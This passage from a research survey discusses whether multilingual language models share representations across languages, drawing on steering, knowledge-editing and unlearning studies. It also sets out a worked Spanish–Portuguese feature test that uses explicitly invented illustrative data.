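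Directions learned in one language also worked in others, and they worked significantly better than in two controls. One control replaced the correct continuations with unrelated words such as "dog" and "give", and the other applied each direction to a different construction. If the directions had only disturbed the model, they should have done about as well in the controls.

The last column of the table gives the change in the transfer score when typological distance increases by one standard deviation. Typological distance measures how much two languages differ across a list of grammatical properties. All the values are negative, so directions carried over better between languages with similar grammar.

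The value of −1.04 comes from one position in the embedded questions, where the researchers could compare only English, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian, so it should not be applied to Spanish and Portuguese. The original scores for this construction were also much higher, so the same proportional drop gives a larger number. In the two constructions that include Spanish and Portuguese, the strongest effect was −0.58. The description of the analysis also does not say whether it includes each language paired with itself. If it does, part of the effect is there only because a direction works best in the language it was derived from.

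The paper gives no separate score for Spanish and Portuguese. Languages of the same family tended to have similar patterns of transfer, but the groups were loose. Each grammatical property had 12 comparisons (four models, each with three positions in the sentence). Transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer in general in seven of the 12 for number agreement, six for pronoun gender and none for embedded questions.

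### Could shared words explain the pattern?

Languages with similar grammar also tend to share words. Boguraev and colleagues compared typological distance, token overlap and the proportion of cognates, and found that all three were correlated. They had too little data to estimate the separate effect of each.

Shared tokens cannot explain all of the transfer, since directions also carried over between languages with different scripts. But shared words could still explain why related languages do better, and the test sentences contain some obvious candidates. These are the examples for number agreement:

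| Language | Beginning of the sentence | Continuation | Continuation in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | El hombre / Los hombres cerca de la alacena | es / son | tiene / tienen |
| Portuguese | O homem / Os homens perto da mesa | é / são | tem / têm |
| Galician | O home / Os homes preto da fiestra | é / son | está / están |

Galician has the same singular verb as Portuguese and the same plural verb, "son", as Spanish. A direction that raises the probability of "son" in Spanish would therefore work in Galician even if it didn't represent grammatical number in general. English and Dutch likewise share "is".

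The second test helps to check this because the researchers kept the learned directions but changed the verbs. In the new examples, Spanish, Portuguese and Galician share no verb forms, and neither do English and Dutch. For number agreement, transfer between languages remained well above the controls, so the directions represent something more general than particular verbs. However, the advantage within families was significant in only two of 12 comparisons, down from seven. This is what one would expect if shared words caused part of the advantage, although a few other comparisons came close to significance, and a weaker overall effect could also make differences harder to detect. Repeating the analysis of typological distance with the new verbs would test the idea directly.

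The amount of training data is another possible explanation. In the one model whose data is public, Boguraev and colleagues found that the languages most similar to the rest of the sample had the most transfer in both directions. They conclude that similarity matters more than the amount of data. For pronoun gender, though, the correlation with data was 0.72, not far below the 0.85 for similarity. These figures come from at most 13 languages.

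Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of data in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* by training 16 small models, each on English and one of Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. They tested whether a sentence in one language made the same grammatical structure more likely in the other, for example whether a Spanish passive made an English passive more likely than an active sentence. This effect is called structural priming and also occurs in bilingual people.

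In models that kept training on both languages, priming into English was significant for all four pairs. Priming from English was significant for Greek but not for Spanish, the opposite of what similarity would predict. The main evidence for an effect of similarity comes from models that switched completely to their second language halfway through training and then largely forgot the first. Among these, priming persisted in all the Dutch and Spanish models but in only one of the Polish and Greek ones. Arnett and colleagues note that Greek also shares almost no tokens with English, so their results cannot separate the effect of grammar from that of vocabulary either.

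Romanian might help separate the effect of shared vocabulary from that of similar grammar. It shares much of its vocabulary with Spanish and Italian, but like Bulgarian it puts "the" at the end of the noun, as in Romanian "bărbatul" and Bulgarian "мъжът" (the man). Boguraev and colleagues include both languages in their number-agreement test. If shared words drive the transfer, directions learned from Romanian should work better in Spanish than in Bulgarian by more than grammatical distance alone would predict. Comparing Serbian in its two scripts would isolate the effect of shared tokens even better.

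## Editing or removing knowledge in one language

Steering and patching change a model's activity only while the researcher applies them. Knowledge editing changes the model's parameters, so its effect lasts, which allows another test of what two languages share. Suppose an investigator uses Spanish text to edit a model so that it answers that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. A Portuguese question should then also get the answer "Microsoft" if the model stores the fact once for both languages, but should still get "Apple" if it keeps a separate copy for each. Unlearning, which means training a model to lose specified knowledge, allows a similar test, in which the investigator removes a fact in Spanish and then asks for it in Portuguese.

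### Success, transfer and damage

*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) scores edits on four properties. Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the edited question, and generality is how often it does so when the question is reworded. Portability measures performance on related questions whose answers depend on the new fact. Locality is how often the answers to unrelated questions stay the same, so low locality means the edit has damaged other knowledge.

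Reliability in a second language is a poor measure of transfer because it also depends on how well the edit worked in the first language. Suppose two methods each edit 100 facts in Spanish. Method A produces the new answer for 80 facts in Spanish and 40 in Portuguese, while method B does so for 40 in Spanish and 36 in Portuguese. A scores higher in Portuguese, but its Portuguese score is only 50% of its Spanish score, compared with 90% for B.

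The investigator should also subtract the cases in which the unedited model would have given the new answer anyway:

transfer = (Portuguese after − Portuguese before) / (Spanish after − Spanish before).

If the unedited model gave 10 of the new answers in each language, transfer is 30/70 = 0.43 for A and 26/30 = 0.87 for B.

### Why an edit fails to reach another language

In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model when an edit does not carry over to other languages. They edited Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in English and tested the edits in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

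One of their methods, ROME, treats part of a layer as a lookup table. A matrix *W* turns a key *k*, a vector that represents the subject of the question, into a value *Wk* that helps the model write the answer. To insert a new fact in English, ROME changes *W* so that the English key *k*₁ produces a value that leads to the new answer. Call the difference between the new value and the old one *r*₁. A German question about the same fact has a different key, *k*₂, and there the edit adds only *α r*₁, where

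*α* = (*k*₁ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *k*₂) / (*k*₁ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *k*₁)

and *C* records how keys vary in ordinary text. If *α* is 1, the whole change reaches the German key, and if it is 0, none of it does.

A German edit would have added its own change, *r*₂. Verma and colleagues split *r*₂ into a part that points in the same direction as *r*₁ and a part *r*⊥ at right angles to it, so that *r*₂ = *γ r*₁ + *r*⊥. The squared difference between what German needs and what it gets, relative to the size of the English change, is then

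(*γ* − *α*)² + |*r*⊥|² / |*r*₁|².

Suppose *r*₁ = (10, 0), *r*₂ = (5, 9) and *α* = 0.2. The German question needs a change of (5, 9) but gets (2, 0). The shortfall along the first axis contributes (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, and the shortfall along the second contributes 0.9² = 0.81. A stronger English edit could make up the first shortfall but not the second, because *r*₁ has no component along the second axis.

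The table gives results for Llama on CounterFact, a set of false facts. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. AlphaEdit is a related method designed to protect existing knowledge. The last two columns are for ROME.

| Tested in | Success, ROME | Success, AlphaEdit | Change that arrives (*α*) | Change missing because of direction (\|*r*⊥\|/\|*r*₁\|) |
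|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51% | 97% | 1 | 0 |
| German | 73% | 90% | 0.212 | 0.913 |
| Hindi | 50% | 59% | 0.025 | 0.901 |
| Urdu | 47% | 54% | 0.015 | 0.882 |
| Chinese | 34% | 58% | 0.086 | 0.966 |

With AlphaEdit, success in German is 92% of success in English, compared with 56 to 61% in the other languages. With ROME, success in German is 143% of success in English. Edits made in English can hardly transfer to German better than they work in English, so this figure must partly reflect different starting points. For example, the model may have given the old answers a lower probability in German, in which case a smaller change would be enough to replace them.

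German also gets much more of the change than the other languages. Language family alone does not explain this, since Hindi and Urdu are Indo-European, like English and German, but get less of the change than Chinese. The shortfall due to direction is much larger than the other shortfall, but it is about the same in every language, so it cannot explain why German gets the most of the change.

Even when Verma and colleagues picked the best of seven layers for each of 82 facts, the missing part was still 0.77 to 0.80. Training the model to represent the same facts more similarly across languages raised *α* for German from 0.212 to 0.858, but success with ROME fell from 73% to 61%. Success may have fallen because *α* was now well above *γ* (0.49), so the edit overshot in the direction that the languages share. Success rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu and hardly changed in Hindi.

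These results are limited evidence against languages sharing representations of facts. The change needed in German has to make the model write a German answer, so it could differ from the English change even if both languages use the same representation of the fact. Verma and colleagues also note that the model may not store the fact in the layer they edit, and that their findings do not rule out shared representations. A Spanish–Portuguese study should calculate the same measure for two Spanish phrasings of one fact, to show how much of the mismatch occurs within a single language.

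### English edits tested in Spanish and Portuguese

Wu and colleagues edited LLaMA2-Chat-7B in English and tested it in 11 other languages, including Spanish and Portuguese. Their scores give partial credit for answers that share some words with the correct one. These are the reliability scores for ROME:

| English | German | Spanish | Vietnamese | Portuguese | Chinese | Russian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
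| 96.4 | 60.8 | 57.4 | 56.9 | 54.9 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 35.4 |

Dividing the Spanish and Portuguese scores by the English score gives 0.60 and 0.57. Both ratios probably overestimate transfer, because partial credit also raises the score of an unedited model. In Thai, four editing methods all scored between 35 and 37, which suggests an unedited model would score about the same. If an unedited model also scored 36 in English and Spanish, transfer to Spanish would be (57.4 − 36) / (96.4 − 36) = 0.35.

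The similar scores for Spanish and Portuguese do not show that the two languages share a representation of these facts, since Vietnamese, unrelated to either, scores between them. Results for individual facts would be more informative. If Spanish and Portuguese share a representation that Vietnamese does not, an edit made in English should carry over to both or neither of them more often than to both or neither of Spanish and Vietnamese.

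A more direct test would edit facts in Spanish and ask for them in Portuguese, but Wu and colleagues edited only in English and Chinese. *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (2023) covers every pair of the same 12 languages, but its method looks up the new fact when it receives a question, so its results are little evidence of what the languages share in the model's parameters. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that editing facts in another language raised Spanish and French scores above the unedited model's. A Spanish–Portuguese test could use the test set described in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026), which has 700 facts, each with an edit, a rewording and an unrelated question in both languages.

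### A shared name or a shared fact

If ROME edits a fact about Steve Jobs, the new answer could carry over between Spanish and Portuguese even if the model otherwise keeps its knowledge in the two languages separate. ROME ties the new answer to a key that the model computes from the subject's name, and "Steve Jobs" has the same tokens in both languages. A successful edit could therefore be misleading as evidence of shared knowledge.

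Shared tokens seem to matter a great deal for how consistently a model answers factual questions across languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, asked three models the same questions in 53 languages and had them rank about ten possible answers. They measured how well the rankings agreed between languages, giving most weight to the top answers, whether or not these were correct. Agreement correlated at 0.61 to 0.65 with the overlap between the languages' tokens in a separate set of translated texts, but only at 0.28 to 0.40 with how closely the languages are related.

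These are correlations, and languages that share tokens may also have more training text or more similar content. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of names more directly. They used ROME to insert six false facts into BLOOM-3b in English, choosing facts whose names had the same tokens in every test language. The table shows the model's score for "Microsoft" relative to "Apple" as Steve Jobs's employer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

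| Tested in | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Vietnamese | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Hungarian | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Greek | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A shared name was therefore not enough for the edit to carry over to Hungarian or Greek. It may still have been necessary for Spanish and Vietnamese, but the experiment could not test this because it included no facts with names that differ between languages. The amount of training text may also explain the difference, since BLOOM's training data included Spanish and Vietnamese but not Hungarian or Greek.

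A model can also fail to connect a fact across languages because it does not recognize a name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer between two languages in either direction, it recalled the fact correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. The largest Gemma model could translate at least one of the two in nearly every case, but still recalled only 64% of the facts in both languages.

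Adding the English name in brackets after the original one raised Llama-3.1-8B's consistency score from 0.74 to 0.82. The English name added no information about the fact itself, so at least some of the inconsistency came from trouble with names.

Some Spanish and Portuguese names and words look different enough to test whether a fact carries over between the languages through shared spelling. Little Red Riding Hood is "Caperucita Roja" in Spanish and "Chapeuzinho Vermelho" in Brazilian Portuguese, and Monday is "lunes" in Spanish and "segunda-feira" in Portuguese. A researcher could teach a model in Spanish that Caperucita Roja was born on a "lunes" and then ask in Portuguese when Chapeuzinho Vermelho was born. If the model answers "segunda-feira", shared spelling of the name or the answer can't explain the transfer. Repeating the test with an invented fact about Steve Jobs, whose name is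 the same in both languages, would show how much a shared name helps.

*Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) uses edits to test whether languages share a stored fact, since a model can give the same answer in two languages from separate copies. The study changes the answer in one language and checks whether it also changes in the other. It finds the most sharing between languages with related scripts. Some pairs with different scripts share little, even though their answers are consistent.

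### Removing facts about invented authors

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether unlearning carries over between languages. In both, the researchers translated TOFU, an English set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They first trained a model on all the authors and then trained it to unlearn two of them (1%).

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught the facts to Aya-Expanse 8B in ten languages, then removed them in one language at a time. They compared three methods. GradDiff lowers the probability of the answers the model should forget while training it to keep the others. GradDiff-KL adds a penalty for drifting from the original model, and NPO (negative preference optimization) works more gradually. The table shows the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer when the researchers removed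 the facts in English.

| Asked in | Before | After GradDiff | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly affects the language it is done in, with partial transfer between languages such as English and French. This describes NPO better than GradDiff, because the fall in French was 38% of the fall in English for NPO but 73% for GradDiff. General damage explains little of the GradDiff result, because the probability of correct French answers about the other authors fell only from 0.97 to 0.87.

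Language family is also only weakly related to how much knowledge is lost. GradDiff removed nearly as much knowledge in Korean and Indonesian, which are unrelated to English, as in French, but very little in Hindi, which is distantly related. Across all language pairs, more knowledge survived when the grammars differed more, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40.

The same study trained the model to answer "Unknown" instead of choosing a national stereotype. Training in English reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. This could mean that the languages share the stereotypes, but the model may just have learned to choose "Unknown" in general.

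Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B in English, German, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. They trained the models to reply with phrases such as "I'm not sure" when asked about the authors they were meant to forget, and scored whether the model's answer had the same meaning as the correct one.

In their main experiment, they taught the model the facts in only one language. It then scored only 4 to 16 out of 100 in the others, so removing the facts could not lower those scores much. They also taught Qwen the facts in three languages at once, which gives a fairer test. The table shows how many points the score in each language dropped when they removed the facts in English.

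| Taught in | Loss in English | Loss in the other two languages |
|---|---|---|
| English, German, Russian | 91 | German 47, Russian 10 |
| English, German, Turkish | 90 | German 49, Turkish 53 |
| English, Chinese, Turkish | 92 | Chinese 10, Turkish 49 |
| English, Chinese, Russian | 93 | Chinese 9, Russian 4 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that both language family and script matter. In these models, script seems to matter far more. Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, lost about as much as German. Russian, which is related to English but uses Cyrillic, lost no more than Chinese. Names may again be part of the reason, because English, German and Turkish can all write an author's name the same way.

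They also found that transfer depends on direction. In the model taught only in Turkish, removing the facts in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, while in the model taught only in English, removing them in Turkish lowered the English score by 16 points. They attribute the difference to the large amount of English in the models' original training data. The difference mostly disappeared when they taught the facts in both languages. In the model taught in English, German and Turkish, transfer was 0.59 from English to Turkish (53/90) and 0.54 from Turkish to English (43/80). Transfer between English and French was similarly balanced in *Multilingual Amnesia*, at 0.73 and 0.71 with GradDiff.

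### Why the two studies disagree

One study taught the facts in every language and the other mostly in one, but results from Xiang and colleagues suggest that this difference matters little. It could matter if teaching the same fact ten times created ten copies, because removing one would leave the rest. But removing the facts in English lowered the German score by 41 points when the researchers had taught them only in German, and by 47 to 49 points when they had also taught them in English and a third language.

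The unlearning method is a more likely explanation, since changing it within *Multilingual Amnesia* roughly halved the transfer from English to French. But Xiang and colleagues found similar patterns with NPO, so the method cannot be the whole explanation. The scoring also differs. A fall in probability from 0.96 to 0.68 may not change the model's written answer, in which case the meaning-based score would show no loss.

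The two studies also used different models and languages. Aya-Expanse transferred a good deal from English to Korean, which shares neither family nor script with English, while Qwen transferred little from English to Chinese or Russian. Testing one model on all these languages, using the same method and score, would show whether script matters less in Aya. Neither study includes Spanish or Portuguese.

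### Losing the answer without losing the fact

Limited transfer would be good evidence that a model stores a fact separately in each language only if unlearning removed the fact itself. Xiang and colleagues found signs that it often does not. They compared hidden states for the same questions before and after unlearning. The similarity between languages changed mostly in the later layers, where the model prepares its answer, and little in the early and middle ones. In a separate analysis, though, the hidden states for Chinese questions had clearly shifted by layer 10, so the earlier layers do change somewhat.

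Another experiment shows that a model can have access to a fact without being able to express it in the language of the question. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen the facts in English, then asked about them in German, Chinese and Russian. The model usually failed to answer in those languages, scoring only 11 in German. Telling it to answer in English raised its score by 61 points for German questions, 29 for Chinese and 30 for Russian.

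If unlearning in Spanish mainly stops the model from writing an answer, it could leave a shared fact intact and have no effect on answers in Portuguese. It could also affect Portuguese answers even if the two languages store the fact separately, because the blocked answer has the same tokens in both. An investigator should therefore remove some facts whose answers are spelled alike, such as "biblioteca", and others whose answers differ, such as "lunes" and "segunda-feira". They should then ask each Portuguese question twice, once for an answer in Portuguese and once for an answer in English.

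## A worked test of whether meaning or spelling is shared

Comparing words that look alike with words that look different can also show whether a single feature responds to meaning or spelling. An investigator who has found a DINNER feature on Spanish "cena" can test it on Portuguese "jantar", which shares only the meaning, and on Portuguese "cena" (scene), which shares only the spelling. All the firing rates, counts and steering results in this study are invented, while results from real studies are cited.

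### The DINNER test

The investigator collects 250 Spanish sentences in which "cena" is a noun meaning dinner, uses 50 to choose the feature and keeps 200 for the test. In the Portuguese sentences, the clue to the meaning must come before the test word. "O diretor gravou a cena" (the director shot the scene) is suitable, but "A cena foi longa" (the scene was long) is not. The feature counts as firing if it is active on the last token of the test word.

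| Test word (invented data) | Meaning | Fires on | Rate | Relative to Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish "cena" | dinner | 160 of 200 | 80% | 100% |
| Portuguese "jantar" | dinner | 112 of 200 | 56% | 70% |
| Portuguese "cena" | scene | 24 of 200 | 12% | 15% |
| Portuguese "janela" | window | 8 of 200 | 4% | 5% |

The last column divides each rate by the 80% rate for Spanish, because a feature misses some sentences even in the language it came from. For example, Karne selected features that fired in both English and Russian, but in a late layer they still missed 15% of the Russian sentences when the wording changed.

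The invented feature fires nearly five times as often on "jantar" as on Portuguese "cena", so it follows meaning much more than spelling. Its label could still be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing labels on hard negatives, which are examples that nearly fit. Portuguese "almoço" (lunch) could be one here. If the feature fires on "almoço" as often as on "jantar", MEAL would be a better label, though the two languages would still share the feature.

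### Many concepts and four cells

DINNER cannot show what happens when form and meaning both match, because its usual Portuguese word looks nothing like "cena". The investigator therefore repeats the test with features for 200 concepts, using a word list sorted by form and meaning. LIBRARY, for example, supplies "biblioteca" for the missing cell. The unrelated words provide a baseline, as unrelated sentences did in Karne's comparison of the two Serbian scripts. These are the average firing rates relative to Spanish:

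| Invented data | Same form | Different form |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 85% | 70% |
| Different meaning | 15% | 5% |

The meaning effect is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row:

(85 + 70)/2 − (15 + 5)/2 = 77.5 − 10 = 67.5 points.

The form effect compares the columns in the same way:

(85 + 15)/2 − (70 + 5)/2 = 50 − 37.5 = 12.5 points.

The interaction measures whether shared spelling matters more when the meaning also matches:

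(85 − 70) − (15 − 5) = 15 − 10 = 5 points.

An interaction this small means little, because which effect is larger depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. Shared spelling raises the rate from 70% to 85% when the meanings match, and from 5% to 15% when they differ. The first increase is larger in percentage points (15 versus 10), but it raises the rate by only about a fifth, while the second triples it.

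The next table compares these results with those for other kinds of features, also invented.

| Features respond to | Both match | Meaning only | Form only | Neither | Meaning effect | Form effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly meaning | 85% | 70% | 15% | 5% | 67.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| mostly spelling | 90% | 10% | 80% | 5% | 7.5 | 77.5 | 5 |
| form and meaning together | 85% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 42.5 | 37.5 | 55 |
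| Romance text in general | 90% | 88% | 86% | 85% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

All four kinds fire on at least 85% of the words that match in both form and meaning, so only the other three cells are useful for distinguishing them.

Shared spelling will probably have some effect even in a model that distinguishes the meanings well. In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, false friends had more similar hidden states in Dutch and English when the two languages used the same starting vector for both words. The difference remained in the last of the model's 12 layers.

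The investigator should also look at individual concepts, because an average of 70% could mean that most features fire on about 70% of the translations, or that 70% of the features always fire and the rest never do. In the second case, only some of the concepts are shared.

### The words around "jantar"

Changing the test word does not remove shared spelling from the rest of the sentence. "O hospital prepara o jantar" (the hospital is preparing dinner) shares "hospital" and "prepara" with the Spanish "El hospital prepara la cena", while "Ontem fizemos o jantar" (yesterday we made dinner) shares no words with "Ayer hicimos la cena". If the feature fires only in sentences like the first, it may be responding to the surrounding words.

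To check this, the investigator uses both kinds of context and also replaces "jantar" with an unrelated word such as "relatório" (report).

| Test word (invented data) | Context with many shared tokens | Context with few shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "jantar" | 76% | 64% |
| "relatório" | 16% | 4% |

The shared context adds 12 points whichever word follows. The advantage of "jantar" over "relatório" is 60 points in both columns, so it does not depend on the surrounding spelling. The contexts with many shared tokens should not hint at dinner more strongly than the others. "Restaurante", for example, would be a problem because it is spelled the same in both languages but also suggests a meal.

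The contexts of the false friends need the same check. The Dutch–English study measured how similar a word's contexts were by averaging the hidden states of everything before the word, using 500 sentences per language. If, by this measure, the "jantar" contexts were much closer to the Spanish dinner contexts than the film-scene contexts were, the investigator would need new sentences.

### Adding a distant language

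A high rate on "jantar" could still come from a representation that only Romance languages use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) reports a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature that makes words for "large" more likely in Romance languages such as French and less likely in other languages, especially English. Someone comparing only Spanish and Portuguese could mistake this feature for a general concept.

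The investigator therefore tests the Spanish features on French and Chinese translations, using French words that do not look like the Spanish ones, such as "dîner" for "cena". The table shows the rate for translations minus the rate for unrelated words in the same language.

| Invented pattern | Portuguese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| general concept | 65 points | 61 points | 55 points |
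| Romance concept | 65 points | 61 points | 6 points |

A sharp drop in transfer just outside the Romance family would be better evidence of a concept specific to Romance languages than a moderate drop from Portuguese to Chinese. The moderate drop is not enough by itself, because transfer also declined gradually with linguistic distance in the grammar experiments by Boguraev and colleagues.

The model must also handle the Chinese words well, which the investigator can check by prompting it for definitions. The investigator can then repeat the study in reverse, finding features in Chinese and testing them in Spanish. If these features work in Chinese and often fire on the Spanish words too, the model shares concepts between the languages, and the original Spanish features were a poor choice. Testing several distant languages is better than testing one. However, *Unveiling the Influence of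 Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* reports that the language-specific neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlap, so those two would not be fully independent tests.

### Steering Portuguese with the Spanish feature

The next step is to activate the Spanish DINNER feature while the model writes Portuguese. If *a* is the feature's current strength, *a*′ the new one and *d* its direction, the steered hidden state is

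*h*′ = *h* + (*a*′ − *a*)*d*.

This changes only the chosen feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that replacing *h* with the SAE's reconstruction would also remove whatever the SAE failed to capture, and that loss alone could affect the output. The investigator sets *a*′ to the feature's average strength on "cena" in the Spanish dinner sentences.

The prompt is "Ontem falamos sobre" (yesterday we talked about). It stops before the article because "o" would favor "jantar" and "a" would favor "cena". The model writes 100 continuations with the DINNER feature added, 100 with a spelling feature for "cena" added and 100 with a random direction added. All the added vectors have the same length.

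| The model writes about (invented data) | DINNER feature | Spelling feature | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dinner, in Portuguese ("o jantar") | 46 | 3 | 3 |
| dinner, in Spanish ("la cena") | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| dinner, in Portuguese but calling it "a cena" | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| a film or theatre scene ("a cena") | 4 | 40 | 2 |
| something else | 32 | 37 | 94 |

The DINNER feature mostly produces the right concept in the right language. The 12 Spanish continuations suggest that it also carries some information about Spanish, and the six continuations that call dinner "a cena" use the Portuguese word with its Spanish meaning. The spelling feature mainly raises the probability of the word "cena", which keeps its ordinary Portuguese meaning, "scene".

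A feature that detects dinner well may still have no such effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave each feature in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores start from the tokens that the feature's direction favors most. The input score measures how often those tokens also activate the feature, and the output score measures how much more likely they become when the feature is turned up. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

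A feature in layer 8 activated on the word "primary", but steering with it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero, but steering with it could make a story mention a girl's hair. Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled the number of related tokens in the steered texts.

The investigator should therefore steer in Spanish first. If the feature cannot make the model write about dinner in Spanish, its failure in Portuguese is not evidence for or against sharing. Choosing features by output score could bias the test, though, because the tokens a Spanish feature promotes might include "cena", and the score could then select features tied to that spelling.

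Another check is mean-difference steering, with dinner sentences as the target and other Spanish sentences as the source. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an SAE version of this method scored half as high as the ordinary version on *CLaS-Bench*. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be the whole reason for the gap.

### When successful steering misleads

Steering can also succeed by a route the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden state of three numbers. Input A gives (2, 0, 1), input B gives (0, 0, 0), and the output is the sum of the second and third numbers. The first number differs between the inputs but does not affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs.

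Replacing B's value along the direction (1, 1, 0) with A's turns B into (1, 1, 0). The output is now 1, the same as for A, so the intervention looks like a success. But A's output normally comes from the third number, which the intervention didn't change.

A test closer to normal use suppresses the DINNER feature where it fires naturally. After "Depois do jantar, lavamos a" (after dinner, we washed the), the model should assign a high probability to "louça" (dishes). If suppressing the feature at "jantar" lowers that probability more than suppressing an equally strong unrelated feature does, the model probably uses the DINNER feature to predict "louça". If the probability doesn't change, other features may be carrying the same information.

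*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation (2026)* suggests a way to estimate how much of a steering effect comes from what languages share. It averages the steering directions from other languages and removes this shared part from the target language's direction. Removing it weakened steering in all 24 combinations of model and language. The remaining direction still worked better than no steering in 52 of 88 more detailed comparisons, so part of the effect may be specific to each language. An investigator could apply this method to DINNER, leaving the other Romance languages out of the average.

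### What each result allows

The table lists what the investigator can conclude from the main patterns, assuming the contexts are balanced.

| Pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| "jantar" and Chinese high, Portuguese "cena" low; steering produces "o jantar" | The feature represents a meaning shared beyond the Romance languages and can influence Portuguese output. |
| Same firing pattern; steering works in Spanish but not in Portuguese | The languages share recognition of the concept. The feature's effect on output may be specific to Spanish. |
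| Same firing pattern; steering fails in both languages | The languages share recognition of the concept. The test says nothing about output. |
| "jantar" and French high, Portuguese "cena" and Chinese low | The concept may belong to the Romance languages, if the model knows the Chinese words well. |
| Portuguese "cena" high, "jantar" low | The feature responds mainly to spelling. |
| "jantar" and Portuguese "cena" high, unrelated words low | The feature responds to either meaning or spelling, perhaps because the SAE has merged two features. |
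| All Portuguese words high, including unrelated ones | The feature responds to Portuguese, Romance or general text. |
| All Portuguese words low | The feature does not carry over. The model may still represent the concept in Portuguese with another feature. |

### Choosing features and measuring uncertainty

The investigator saved 200 sentences for the test because a search through thousands of features will find some that fit by chance. Suppose 1,024 features each fire on a random half of all sentences. Each has a 1/1,024 chance of firing on all of ten given sentences, so on average one will look like a perfect DINNER feature, even though it will fire on only about half of new sentences.

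Some of the new sentences should express the concept without the word "cena", using "cenamos" (we had dinner) or "la comida de la noche" (the evening meal), for example. If they all contained "cena", a feature that responds to spelling would pass as easily as one that responds to meaning. The investigator should also use one group of concepts to choose the layer, the SAE and the rule for selecting features, and calculate the results on another group.

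Sentences about the same concept are not independent evidence. Suppose the meaning-only cell contains 100 concepts with 50 sentences each, and the features fire on 56% of the sentences. Treating all 5,000 sentences as independent gives a standard error of √(0.56 × 0.44 / 5,000), or 0.7 points. If the rates for individual concepts have a standard deviation of 28 points, the standard error across concepts is 28/√100 = 2.8 points, four times as large. The 95% interval for the firing rate is then about 50.5% to 61.5%, or 63% to 77% of the Spanish rate if that rate is exactly 80%.

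*evalci (2026)*, which presents software for comparing language models, cites a similar problem with repeated answers to the same question, where the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one. Karne avoided this problem by resampling features instead of single sentences. Here, the investigator would draw 200 concepts at random with replacement, keep each concept's results for all its cells, recalculate the three effects and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the 10,000 values for each effect would give its interval.

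Word frequency also has to be similar across the cells, since in the Dutch–English study it explained much of the apparent benefit of shared spelling. When matching is impossible, the investigator can fit a regression:

firing ~ meaning + form + meaning × form + frequency + (1 | concept).

The last term gives each concept its own starting level, so that a feature that fires often everywhere does not distort the comparison.

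### Words with several senses

Words like "banco", which can mean a bank or a bench in both Spanish and Portuguese, make it possible to vary the meaning while keeping the spelling fixed. A feature for the financial sense should fire on Spanish "Saqué dinero del banco" (I took money out of the bank) and Portuguese "Tirei dinheiro do banco", but not on "Me senté en el banco" (I sat down on the bench) or "Sentei-me no banco". A feature that tracks spelling would fire on all four sentences.

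*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words (2025)* reports that deeper layers and attention help to separate the senses of a word, and that SAEs designed to better balance accuracy and sparsity are not necessarily better at separating senses. A feature that fires on both senses of "banco" may therefore reflect the choice of layer or SAE, even if the model can distinguish the two.

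### Split and merged features

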